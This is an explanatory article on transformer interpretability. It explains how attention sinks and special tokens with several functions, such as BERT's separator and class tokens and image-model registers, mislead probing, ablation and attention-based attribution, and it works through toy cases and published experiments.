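# Tokens and channels with several functions, and how they mislead interpretability research

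## Tokens, attention and three ways of measuring a model

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of small units called tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches in an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models and many image models now use some version of it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such a network. Often they pick one token's position in the sequence, measure something there, and infer what that position is for. This is difficult when one position has several functions, and to see why, it helps to know how tokens exchange information.

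### From text and images to hidden states

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents a text model of the same name with a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 for two openly released language models. A language model looks up a learned vector for each token, and BERT adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

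*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes an image as a sequence of square patches, with each patch treated as a token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. A learned linear map turns the raw pixel values of each patch into a vector, and the network then handles patches much as it would handle words.

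The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, and its coordinates are its dimensions or channels. There are 768 of them in the base versions of BERT and of the image transformer, and 2,880 in OpenAI's two models. A layer does not replace the hidden state; it adds to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update of token $i$ at layer $l$ in two steps (leaving out a rescaling before each):

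$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(\text{all visible tokens}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The feed-forward block (FFN) processes each position separately, so information can move from one token to another only through attention. If a comma's hidden state contains the topic of the paragraph, it got there through an attention head. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it, so one vector can carry information from many components to many later ones. At the end of a language model, a matrix converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and these scores become the probabilities of the next token.

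### One attention head

Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, 12 in the base version of BERT and 64 in OpenAI's models. A head has its own learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn every hidden state into a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value vector $v_i = x_iW_V$. The head then compares the query of the receiving token $i$ with the key of each token $j$:

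$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Dot products tend to grow with that number, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where the network can still learn. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights. The output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps it back to the size of the hidden state before the model adds it in. A token's key therefore determines how much attention it gets, and its value vector what it passes on. Because every head has its own matrices, the same token can have a large value vector in one head and a negligible one in another.

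A token with a small attention weight can contribute more to the output than a token with a large one. Suppose that tokens A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10). The softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the output is (0.665, 1.145). C gets only 9% of the attention, but it adds 0.900 to the second coordinate, which is more than the 0.665 that A adds to the first.

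If every score drops by 100, to −98, −99 and −100, as if none of the three tokens matched the query, the weights stay the same and still sum to one, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A standard head must therefore distribute all of its attention even when every match is poor. It can keep its output small only by putting the weight on tokens whose value vectors are small or cancel each other. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of attention from many others.

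OpenAI's two models are an exception because each head has a learned bias $b$ in the softmax denominator, which becomes $e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. With $b = 0$, the weights in the example sum to 0.92 for the original scores and to almost zero for the lowered ones. Such a head can output almost nothing without needing a token to absorb its attention. Findings about where inactive heads in standard models place their attention may therefore not apply to these two models.

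### Causal and bidirectional attention

Models also differ in which tokens a head may use. Under causal attention, token $i$ can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. If one writes the weights as a table with a row for each receiving token, everything above the diagonal is empty, a pattern that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates. Models that generate text work this way, because their training task is to predict the next token and a view of that token would give the answer away. (In OpenAI's models, every other layer narrows the view further, to a window of 128 tokens.)

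BERT and the image transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues use bidirectional attention, in which every token can attend to every other. BERT could not learn by next-token prediction because it could already see the next token. Devlin and colleagues instead selected 15% of the tokens for prediction, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover them using the context on both sides.

In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, in every head and every layer. If that token is always the same start marker, its hidden state is the same for every prompt and holds no information about the text that follows. Only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. BERT's first token, by contrast, can gather information from the entire input.

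### Special tokens and their official jobs

Besides the user's words or the patches of a picture, a sequence contains special tokens that the model's format adds, each with an official function. The table's descriptions of text tokens come from Hugging Face's *Chat templates* and *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the latter being part of the documentation for a widely used software library.

| Token | Official job |
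|---|---|
| Start | Marks the beginning of a sequence |
| End | Marks the end of a sequence |
| Separator | Divides two sentences within one input |
| Class | Represents the input as a whole, for classification |
| Padding | Fills up shorter inputs so that a batch has one common length |
| Chat-template | Mark who is speaking and where a message starts or stops |
| Register | Gives an image model extra positions that match no patch |

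Every BERT input begins with a class token, written [CLS], and a classifier reads the token's final hidden state. During pretraining, BERT used that state to predict whether the second sentence in the input followed the first in the source text or came from elsewhere, and it reached 97% to 98% accuracy. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until the model is trained further on a particular task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted the class token for images. In both models, the token's intended function concerns the last layer, and the training objective doesn't specify what its hidden state must contain in the middle layers.

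According to Hugging Face, attention mechanisms ignore padding tokens. They do so because of a mask, a list that accompanies the input and marks which positions count. A padding token has a key and a value vector like any other token, so it takes part in attention if a system passes no mask.

Chat-template tokens exist because a chat model continues a single sequence of tokens. The template converts a list of messages into that sequence and inserts markers for the speakers and the message boundaries. Many templates also append a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and Hugging Face warns that without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Formats vary, and two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers. The closing markers are the same in every conversation, but under causal attention the model can attend to the entire request from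 their positions.

Registers are tokens used in image models. *DINO-QPM* (2026) explains that, like the class token, they have no location in the picture, and that they store global information that users of the model discard afterwards. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) gives another purpose, keeping artifacts out of the patch tokens, which was the original reason for adding registers.

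### Probing, ablation and attribution

Suppose a BERT model trained on labelled film reviews classifies reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher wants to know what its class token does at layer 6.

Probing tests what can be read from the hidden state. The researcher runs a few thousand reviews through the model, saves the class token's hidden state $h$ at layer 6 for each, and trains a small classifier on these vectors, for instance $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. If this probe labels 90% of unseen reviews correctly where guessing would get 50%, researchers usually conclude that the hidden state contains the sentiment. But a powerful probe may have learned the task itself, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels. Even a clean result is correlational, as Ferrando and colleagues and *A Philosophical Introduction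 to Language Models* (2024) both stress. It shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether any later layer uses it.

Ablation interferes with the model. The researcher overwrites the class token's hidden state at layer 6, runs the remaining layers, and counts the new errors. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the average state over many reviews, or the state from another review (shuffle ablation, which Ferrando and colleagues call resample intervention). Researchers normally take a large drop in accuracy to show that the model needs what they removed. But the later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in ordinary operation, in which case part of the damage comes from how unusual the replacement is. A small drop is ambiguous too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michel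 and colleagues silenced BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most of them contributed little. If two heads do the same work, removing either one barely reduces accuracy, but removing both may reduce it a lot.

Attribution divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input or of the model. The simplest method deletes one word and measures how the output changes. If deleting "superb" from the review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, "superb" gets a score of 0.35, which is usually taken to mean that the prediction depended on the word by roughly that much. Other methods use gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change without deleting anything, or trace attention through the network.

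For a while, many researchers treated attention weights themselves as the shares. Kadem and Zheng describe how that practice lost its footing: Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. The example with tokens A, B and C points to another weakness, since attention weights rank A first while the lengths of the weighted value vectors rank C first. In a language model one can go further and compute how much a single head, reading from position $j$, adds directly to the logit of a word $w$:

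$$a_{nj}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_V W_O\, u_w$$

where $n$ is the last position and $u_w$ is the column for $w$ in the matrix that produces the logits. Here too there is a catch. The vector $x_j^{l-1}$ is the hidden state at position $j$ one layer down, which by then includes whatever earlier heads wrote into it. Credit that goes to the position of a comma may belong to a phrase ten words back.

Each method assigns a number to a position, and the researcher infers the position's function from that number. This inference would be fairly safe if every position had a single function. But suppose the class token at layer 6 holds a summary of the review and also receives attention from idle heads. A probe finds the sentiment. Zeroing the token ruins the predictions, perhaps because the summary is gone and perhaps because the idle heads now read something they should not. Attention weights attribute most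 of the prediction to the token, even though some of that attention comes from heads that took almost nothing from it. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) described the functions of special tokens as "not yet well understood" and noted that many studies of attention had left those tokens out. What can a researcher conclude from a probe, an ablation or an attribution when the token has more than one function?

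## What it means for one token to have several functions

A token has a function if something its position provides affects the model's output. Information in a hidden state that doesn't affect the output gives the token no function, even if a probe can easily find it. A token is overloaded if its position serves two or more functions in the same model. What a probe, an ablation or an attribution can show about a token depends on its functions and how similar their effects are.

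### Four functions

A rest position is a token on which a head can place its attention while adding almost nothing to the receiving token. A label readout is a token whose final hidden state a classifier turns into the model's answer. A storage token holds an intermediate result, such as the topic of a paragraph, that a later part of the model uses. A boundary or position marker indicates where a segment starts or stops, or how far into the sequence a token is. These functions lead to different expectations:

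| Function | Value vector | Attention it receives | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest position | Close to zero in the heads that rest there | Large, often from many positions | Zeroing the value vector changes little, but blocking attention to the token can do damage |
| Label readout | No prediction, because the classifier reads the hidden state directly | No prediction | Answers fall to chance, even with an average state in the token's place |
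| Storage | Varies with the input in the heads that read it | Comes from the positions that use the result, and may be small | The result is missing; a state from another input brings in that input's result |
| Boundary or position marker | Not small, and much the same for every input | Depends on where tokens stand more than on what they mean | Segments or positions blur; the same marker's state from another input does little harm |

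The small value vector of a rest position is a matter of arithmetic. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on token $s$, and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the sequence. With 90% of the attention on $s$, an output no longer than 0.05 and no value vector longer than 1, the value vector of $s$ can be at most 0.17 long. Anything longer would push the output past 0.05, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel it.

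A small value vector can still have an effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sinks in language models tend to point against those of content tokens, and interprets the sinks as suppressors of weak, noisy attention. This is plausible, because a sink that receives 90% of the attention and has a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, which is enough to cancel nearly everything that tokens with value vectors of length 1 can add with the remaining 10%. Whether a value vector is small enough to call the attention resting therefore depends on what the other tokens contribute.

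When a model's label is read from a token, replacing that token's state with an average can't indicate the right answer for a particular input. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced an image model's class token with an average state, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes.

Boundary markers are easiest to see in models that take several images in one prompt, with delimiter tokens around each image. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that an image's tokens attend strongly to that image's delimiter, so they all receive the same extra vector. The third image's own delimiter contributed about 15 times as much to it as the second image's delimiter and 30 times as much as the first's. When Lee and colleagues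 removed the delimiters or replaced them with the token that opens a chat message, the image boundaries disappeared from the attention pattern and accuracy fell, so not every special token can mark a boundary. The delimiters probably already have more than one function, because they also absorb attention that would otherwise go to the other images.

The start token of a language model is a less tidy example. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved the token from the first position to the ninth in two models, and the attention sink moved with it. In a third model, which has no start token, the first position received up to 99% of one head's attention, but a probe trained to classify passages by topic, with four topics to choose from, did no better there than guessing. This is expected, since causal attention prevents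 the first position from seeing later tokens. The heads do pick up the identity of the token in that position. The researchers also found that replacing the start token's embedding removed 40% of the absolute-position signal that reaches the earliest positions through the hidden states. So the token helps to mark position and receives much attention, but it stores nothing about the text.

In broadcast, many positions attend to one token with a sizeable value vector. The term describes how information travels but doesn't specify what the information is, which can be a constant from a marker or a result from a storage token. Both kinds of token appear as a vertical stripe in a plot of the attention weights, as does a rest position. For this reason, Fesser and colleagues define a sink by its share of attention alone, without assuming a mechanism.

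### At the same moment or at different ones

An overloaded token may have several functions at once, when two later components use the same hidden state at one layer on the same input. It may also have different functions at different layers. In DINOv2, a family of image models, the class token is the main sink in the early layers and patches take over deeper in the network, but the class token's final state still summarises the image. A token's function may also depend on the head. In one DINOv2 model, some heads have a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one. A token may also store a result on some inputs and be a rest position on others.

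When a token's functions belong to different heads or layers, a researcher can change the token's value vector in one head and leave it alone everywhere else. If both functions run through the same head at the same time, the researcher instead needs a replacement state that alters one function and preserves the other.

Averages over inputs can mislead too, because a model that depends completely on a token for a few inputs can look as if it depends mildly on that token for all of them. Suppose a separator holds an essential result on a fifth of inputs and is a rest position on the others. Destroying its content lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on that fifth and has no effect on the other inputs, so the average loss is 10 points.

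### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Overloading is easy to confuse with polysemanticity and superposition, two terms interpretability researchers use for internal parts that carry several meanings. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as neurons that fire in response to many unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, such as five features in a two-dimensional space. This works if each feature is rarely present, because the features then seldom interfere with each other.

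Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two features stored along the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit into two dimensions without overlapping, but each of the two neurons still responds to both.

Polysemanticity and superposition concern how a vector encodes features, whereas overloading concerns what the model uses a position for. Suppose one coordinate of a separator's hidden state encodes only a boundary and another encodes only the topic. No neuron is polysemantic and nothing is in superposition, but the separator is overloaded if later layers use both coordinates. Conversely, a token can hold a hundred features in superposition and have the single function of storing them. A method that untangled superposition perfectly would list the features in a hidden state, but researchers would still have to find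 out which ones later layers use.

### A faulty inference

Arguments from a measurement to a function often have this form:

1. The measurement singles out token T.
2. T has function F.
3. Therefore the measurement is evidence about F.

Suppose the class token of the film-review classifier stores a summary of the review and receives 60% of the attention in the middle layers. Those layers may still make little use of the summary, because attention may go to the token by default when a head has nothing relevant to read elsewhere. To conclude that the layers use the summary heavily, we also have to assume that the token has no other function that would produce the same attention pattern. This assumption usually goes unstated, and it can easily be false for an overloaded token.

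Bayes' rule makes the loss precise. Let $M$ be the measurement and $G$ a rival explanation of it:

$$\frac{P(F \mid M)}{P(G \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid G)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(G)}$$

If 60% attention is just as likely when heads rest on the token as when they read a summary from it, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the measurement doesn't change the odds. If 60% attention is three times as likely under $F$ as under $G$, the odds triple. Such an argument can therefore be weak but still useful, and a researcher can strengthen it by choosing a measurement for which $F$ and $G$ predict different results.

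Neuroimaging researchers call a version of this problem reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a brain region that is active during fear and concludes that the person being scanned is afraid, although many other mental processes activate the same region. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) draws on neuroscience to describe two gaps in interpretability arguments. The first is that a model may not use information that it represents. The second is that showing a component matters doesn't establish what it does, since the same damage after an intervention may fit several accounts of the component.

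### Decodable information need not be used

The gap between representing information and using it is widest for probes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this gap by training models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The main verbs in the roughly 70,000 training pairs were all in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help with any decision. They then froze the trained models and probed their sentence vectors for tense, using new sentences that varied in it.

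Ravichander and colleagues tested four models and three grammatical properties, and found that probes generally detected a property about as well when it was useless for the model's task as when it was useful. For the simplest model, which adds up word vectors, probes for tense were 82.2% accurate when the model's training data had only one tense, and 82.4% accurate when an equally large training set mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

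Much of the unused information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%, which is still above chance. In a further experiment with synthetic data, the models encoded even properties that were pure noise with respect to the task. These were small models from before transformers became standard, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

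The mechanism still applies to transformers, which may be especially prone to it because their hidden states accumulate what each layer writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions such "leftover" information from earlier processing as one reason why a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. A class token or separator that attends to the whole text in layer 2 may still contain the topic in layer 20, many layers after the last head that used it.

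### Presence and content

Ablation tests whether the output changes, but the change may have little to do with the function that interests the researcher. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks responsible for each of six tasks in five language models. Zeroing a task's components hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the components for the other tasks, or 5.4 points with a different attribution method, largely because the same feed-forward blocks turned up for every task. An ablation that damages every task reveals little about how the model does any one of them. Li and Subramani studied components, not tokens, but ablating a token that many heads rely on can mislead researchers in the same way.

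The choice of replacement matters just as much. A researcher can replace $a(x)$, the state normally at some position on input $x$, with $a(x')$, the state from a different input, or with something implausible, such as a vector of zeros. If performance suffers with $a(x')$, the model shows content dependence, meaning that it needs the information about $x$ in particular. If the model works about as well with $a(x')$ but fails with the implausible replacement, it shows presence dependence, meaning that it needs a state of the usual sort at the position, which any input can supply. Parodi and colleagues found that some image models depend on their registers in this second way.

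A token can show both kinds of dependence, and a single zero ablation measures them together. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or create a combination of states that never occurred in training.

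To separate them, Li and Janson look for the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage when it replaces the component's state on every input. A constant contains no information about any particular input, so deletion is complete whichever constant one picks. Whatever extra damage zeros do beyond $a^*$ must then come from spoofing:

$$\Delta_{\text{zero}} = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + (\Delta_{\text{zero}} - \Delta_{\text{opt}})$$

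Here $\Delta$ is the increase in the model's loss. Li and Janson computed both terms for the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where it must name the person who receives something in a sentence. For the median component, the best constant, $a^*$, raised the loss 11.1% as much as zeros did. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect did not come from lost information. Mean ablation was better, but the best constant still raised the loss only 33.0% as much as the mean did. Both percentages are upper limits on the share due to deletion, since even $a^*$ may spoof a little if later layers treat every possible state as meaningful.

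### Three cases that look alike

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how misleading the standard measurements can be. The model must output each input's label $y$, which is +1 or −1 equally often. One position, the reader, produces the answer. Its attention head gives weight 0.9 to token $s$ and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens.

In cases A and B, $s$ has the value vector $(3, y)$ and all other tokens have value zero, so the head adds

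$$0.9 \times (3, y) = (2.7,\ 0.9y)$$

to the reader. A later layer answers only if the first coordinate of this update is at least 1. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. The cases differ in where the answer comes from. In case A, the later layer takes the sign of the second coordinate, so the label comes from $s$. In case B, it ignores the second coordinate and takes the label from the reader's own hidden state, which already contains $y$.

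The usual measurements are the same for both models. Attention to $s$ is 0.9, and a probe on the hidden state of $s$ predicts the label with 100% accuracy. Zeroing the value vector of $s$ makes the update (0, 0), which is below the threshold, so the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A researcher would naturally conclude from these results that both models get the label from $s$, but only the model in case A does.

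Replacing the value vector of $s$ with its average, (3, 0), instead of zero separates the two cases. The update becomes (2.7, 0), which passes the threshold. In case A, the second coordinate no longer has a sign, so the model can only guess and its accuracy is 50%. In case B, the model answers from the reader's state and its accuracy stays at 100%. In Li and Janson's terms, the whole loss under zero ablation is deletion in case A, where no constant does better than 50%, and spoofing in case B, where the only thing missing was the 3.

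Inserting the value vector from an input with the opposite label, $(3, -y)$, gives an even clearer result. Accuracy falls to 0% in case A and stays at 100% in case B. Guessing or general disruption would still produce some right answers, so the 0% in case A means that the model is using the inserted label. A randomly chosen donor input would lower accuracy in case A only to 50%, because half of all donors have the right label.

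In case C, $s$ is a rest position. Its hidden state still encodes $y$, but the head's value matrix discards $y$, so its value vector is zero. The reader's own state contains $y$ again. This time there is no threshold, and the other tokens have a value of +4 on the coordinate that determines the answer. They receive 0.1 of the attention, so they add 0.4, and the model outputs the sign of $y + 0.4$, which is 1.4 or −0.6. The answer is therefore always right.

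Zeroing the value vector of $s$ changes nothing, because it is already zero. But if a researcher blocks attention to $s$ and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the other tokens add the full 4. The sum $y + 4$ is then 5 or 3, so the model always answers +1 and accuracy drops to 50%. Errors begin once the other tokens receive more than a quarter of the attention.

| Measurement or intervention | Case A: label comes from $s$ | Case B: label comes from the reader | Case C: $s$ is a rest position |
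|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to $s$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy of a probe on $s$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model accuracy without intervention | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero the value vector of $s$ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Replace it with its mean | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert the value vector for the opposite label | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Block attention to $s$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Something like case C can arise in a trained model. Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head model on a synthetic task, and it developed a sink with a value vector close to zero. Zeroing that vector left the model's mean squared error at 0.0187, whereas redirecting attention from the sink to other tokens raised it to 0.144.

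Many ablation studies zero a token's whole hidden state instead of its value vector, which makes case C look like the other two. Without bias terms, a hidden state of zeros produces a key of zeros and therefore a score of 0. If nine other tokens each have a score of 0, $s$ normally needs a score of $\ln 81$, or about 4.39, to receive 0.9 of the attention. Ablation lowers that score to 0, so all ten tokens receive 0.1, the other nine add $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, and the model answers +1 to every input. In all three cases, $s$ then has a normal attention weight of 0.9, the probe is 100% accurate, and the model's accuracy under zero ablation is 50%. Yet the model takes the label from $s$ in case A, needs only a constant from it in case B, and needs it in case C to keep attention away from the other tokens.

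## Attention that rests on a token and attention that reads from it

The idea that a head can attend heavily to a token while taking almost nothing from it comes from early work on BERT. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded the attention of all 144 heads. Each input held two paragraphs and two separators in at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would have received if attention were spread evenly.

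### What BERT's heads do with the separator

Other positions might attend to a separator because it stores a summary of its paragraph. But a separator would have to attend to the paragraph to build that summary, and Clark and colleagues found that separators direct more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. This is evidence against storage but doesn't rule it out, because if the separators' value vectors are short, the rest of the attention may still supply most of what a separator receives.

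The behaviour of single heads led Clark and colleagues to propose instead that attention to a separator is a no-op, which a head performs when its usual function doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb, and they mostly attend to a separator. A separator suits this role because every input contains one and BERT's training never masks it.

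They tested the proposal by computing how much the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each attention weight. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, this gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients with respect to that attention become very small. This could be because the separators' value vectors are near zero, or because they are longer but point in a direction that later layers don't use. The gradient also measures only the effect of a small change in one attention weight with the others held fixed. Blocking the separators would move over half of the attention in some layers onto other tokens, and the gradient doesn't predict the effect of such a large change.

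The pattern also depends on training. Rogers and colleagues describe work by Kovaleva and others showing that the separator and class tokens both attract a lot of attention after fine-tuning, though how much depends on the task.

### Weighting attention by the size of what it delivers

Clark and colleagues had inferred the no-op without measuring value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured them, using 992 passages from the same data. They replaced the attention weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that token $j$ actually adds to the output at position $i$:

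$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant. The attention weights showed the same peaks on the class token, the separators and punctuation that Clark and colleagues had found. By the new measure, the contributions of these tokens were generally small.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the more attention a separator gets, the shorter its vector tends to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the class token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This is good evidence that BERT's attention rests on separators, because the no-op account predicts that short vectors will offset high attention weights there.

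BERT seems to discount uninformative words mainly through their value vectors rather than through attention weights, and separators may be an extreme case of this. Common words have shorter value vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

This is a serious problem for attribution by attention weights, and averaging over heads makes it worse. Suppose a layer has ten heads. Eight put 0.9 of their attention on a separator whose value vectors have length 0.1, and two put 0.9 on the word "superb", whose value vectors have length 5. Average attention is 0.72 for the separator and 0.18 for "superb", so the separator seems four times as important, but the averages mostly reflect how many heads are inactive. The lengths of the separator's contributions add up to 8 × 0.09 = 0.72, while those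 of "superb" add up to 2 × 4.5 = 9.

Researchers can use machine translation to check which measure is better, because reference data show which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and extracted word pairs from its attention, once by weight and once by vector length. The pairs extracted by vector length were more accurate.

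Still, a long vector may contain no information about the input. If a token adds the same long vector to every position for every input, its contribution is large when measured by length, but crediting the prediction to that token would be misleading.

### Resting and broadcast as measurable patterns

Fesser and colleagues make measurable predictions for resting and broadcast. They call resting an adaptive NOP, after the machine instruction that does nothing. It is "adaptive" because the same head still acts at other positions. In broadcast, each position $i$ that attends to the sink $s$ receives roughly $a_{is}v_s$, the sink's value vector scaled by the attention weight.

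Their bound on the value vector of a resting sink follows from splitting the head's output into the sink's part and the rest:

$$o_i = a_{is} v_s + r_i, \qquad \|r_i\| \le \epsilon V_{\max}$$

The other tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so their joint contribution $r_i$ can't be longer than $\epsilon V_{\max}$. If the whole output is no longer than $\delta$, then $a_{is}v_s$ is no longer than $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by $a_{is}$, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, gives the bound. A head can also output nothing when its value vectors cancel out, but the bound shows that this option therefore disappears as attention concentrates on one token. When the sink gets all the attention, the output is $v_s$, so the head outputs nothing only if $v_s$ is zero.

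For broadcast, stack the outputs for all receiving positions into a matrix $O$ with one row each. If the sink dominates the attention,

$$O \approx a_s v_s^{\top}$$

where $a_s$ lists the weights that the positions give to the sink. With weights of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and $v_s = (2, 1)$, the rows are (1.90, 0.95), (1.80, 0.90) and (1.70, 0.85). They all point in the same direction, which makes this a rank-one matrix. Real outputs are only close to rank one, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them. It equals 1 when all rows are parallel and grows as they spread into other directions.

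The prediction holds only if $v_s$ is sizeable, because each row can deviate from the rank-one pattern by as much as $\epsilon V_{\max}$. If the sink gets 90% of the attention and every value vector has length 1, the deviation is at most 0.1, and the shared part has length 0.9. If the sink's value vector instead has length 0.1, the shared part shrinks to 0.09, which is less than the possible deviation, so the rows can point in any direction. Diagnosing broadcast therefore requires both a sink value vector of ordinary length and a stable rank near 1.

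### Two tasks with known answers

To check these signs, Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that call for one mechanism or the other. In the resting task, a single head receives 32 random vectors. It must output zero for those that point to one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the others, so a head that is always active or always inactive can't solve the task. In every run, training produced a sink with a value vector near zero instead of a set of vectors that cancel. The sink formed fastest when about half of the positions required a zero output. It also formed when those positions required only a weaker output instead of zero.

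In a variant of the task with a dedicated first token, positions that needed no update gave this token 99.29% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.22%. Its value vector had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The model worked just as well with this vector set to zero, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. The attention to this token could therefore transmit a large update, but it normally transmitted almost nothing because the value vector was so small.

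The broadcast task uses a model with two layers and one head per layer. In every sequence, the token that lies furthest along a fixed direction is the source, and the model must add a rotated copy of it to all positions. The sink's position therefore varies between inputs. After training, the first layer put 92.9% of its attention on the source and the second put 96.7%.

Zero ablation suggested that both layers matter, the first somewhat more. Zeroing the source's value vector raised the error from 0.048 to 4.37 in the first layer and to 3.07 in the second. Fesser and colleagues then replaced this vector with the value vector of another sequence's source and measured how far the outputs were from the correct outputs for that source. In the second layer, the swap reduced this distance from 1.914 to 0.230, so the outputs took on the inserted content. In the first layer, the swap reduced it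 only to 1.868.

The second layer therefore delivered the source's content to the outputs, although zeroing did more damage in the first. The first layer's value vector evidently supported something else the model needed. Inserting an ordinary token's value vector in the second layer changed the outputs about as much as inserting the other source's did, but it increased the distance to 2.123. A large change to the output therefore doesn't show that the intended information has been transferred.

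### Both kinds of sink in one image model

DINOv2-G, the "giant" version of DINOv2, contains both kinds of sink. For each sink, Fesser and colleagues compared the length of its value vector with a baseline from other tokens and computed the stable rank of the update. One cluster, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times as long as the baseline. A second cluster, in the deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and updates close to rank one. CLIP Large, an image model from OpenAI, showed the same two clusters.

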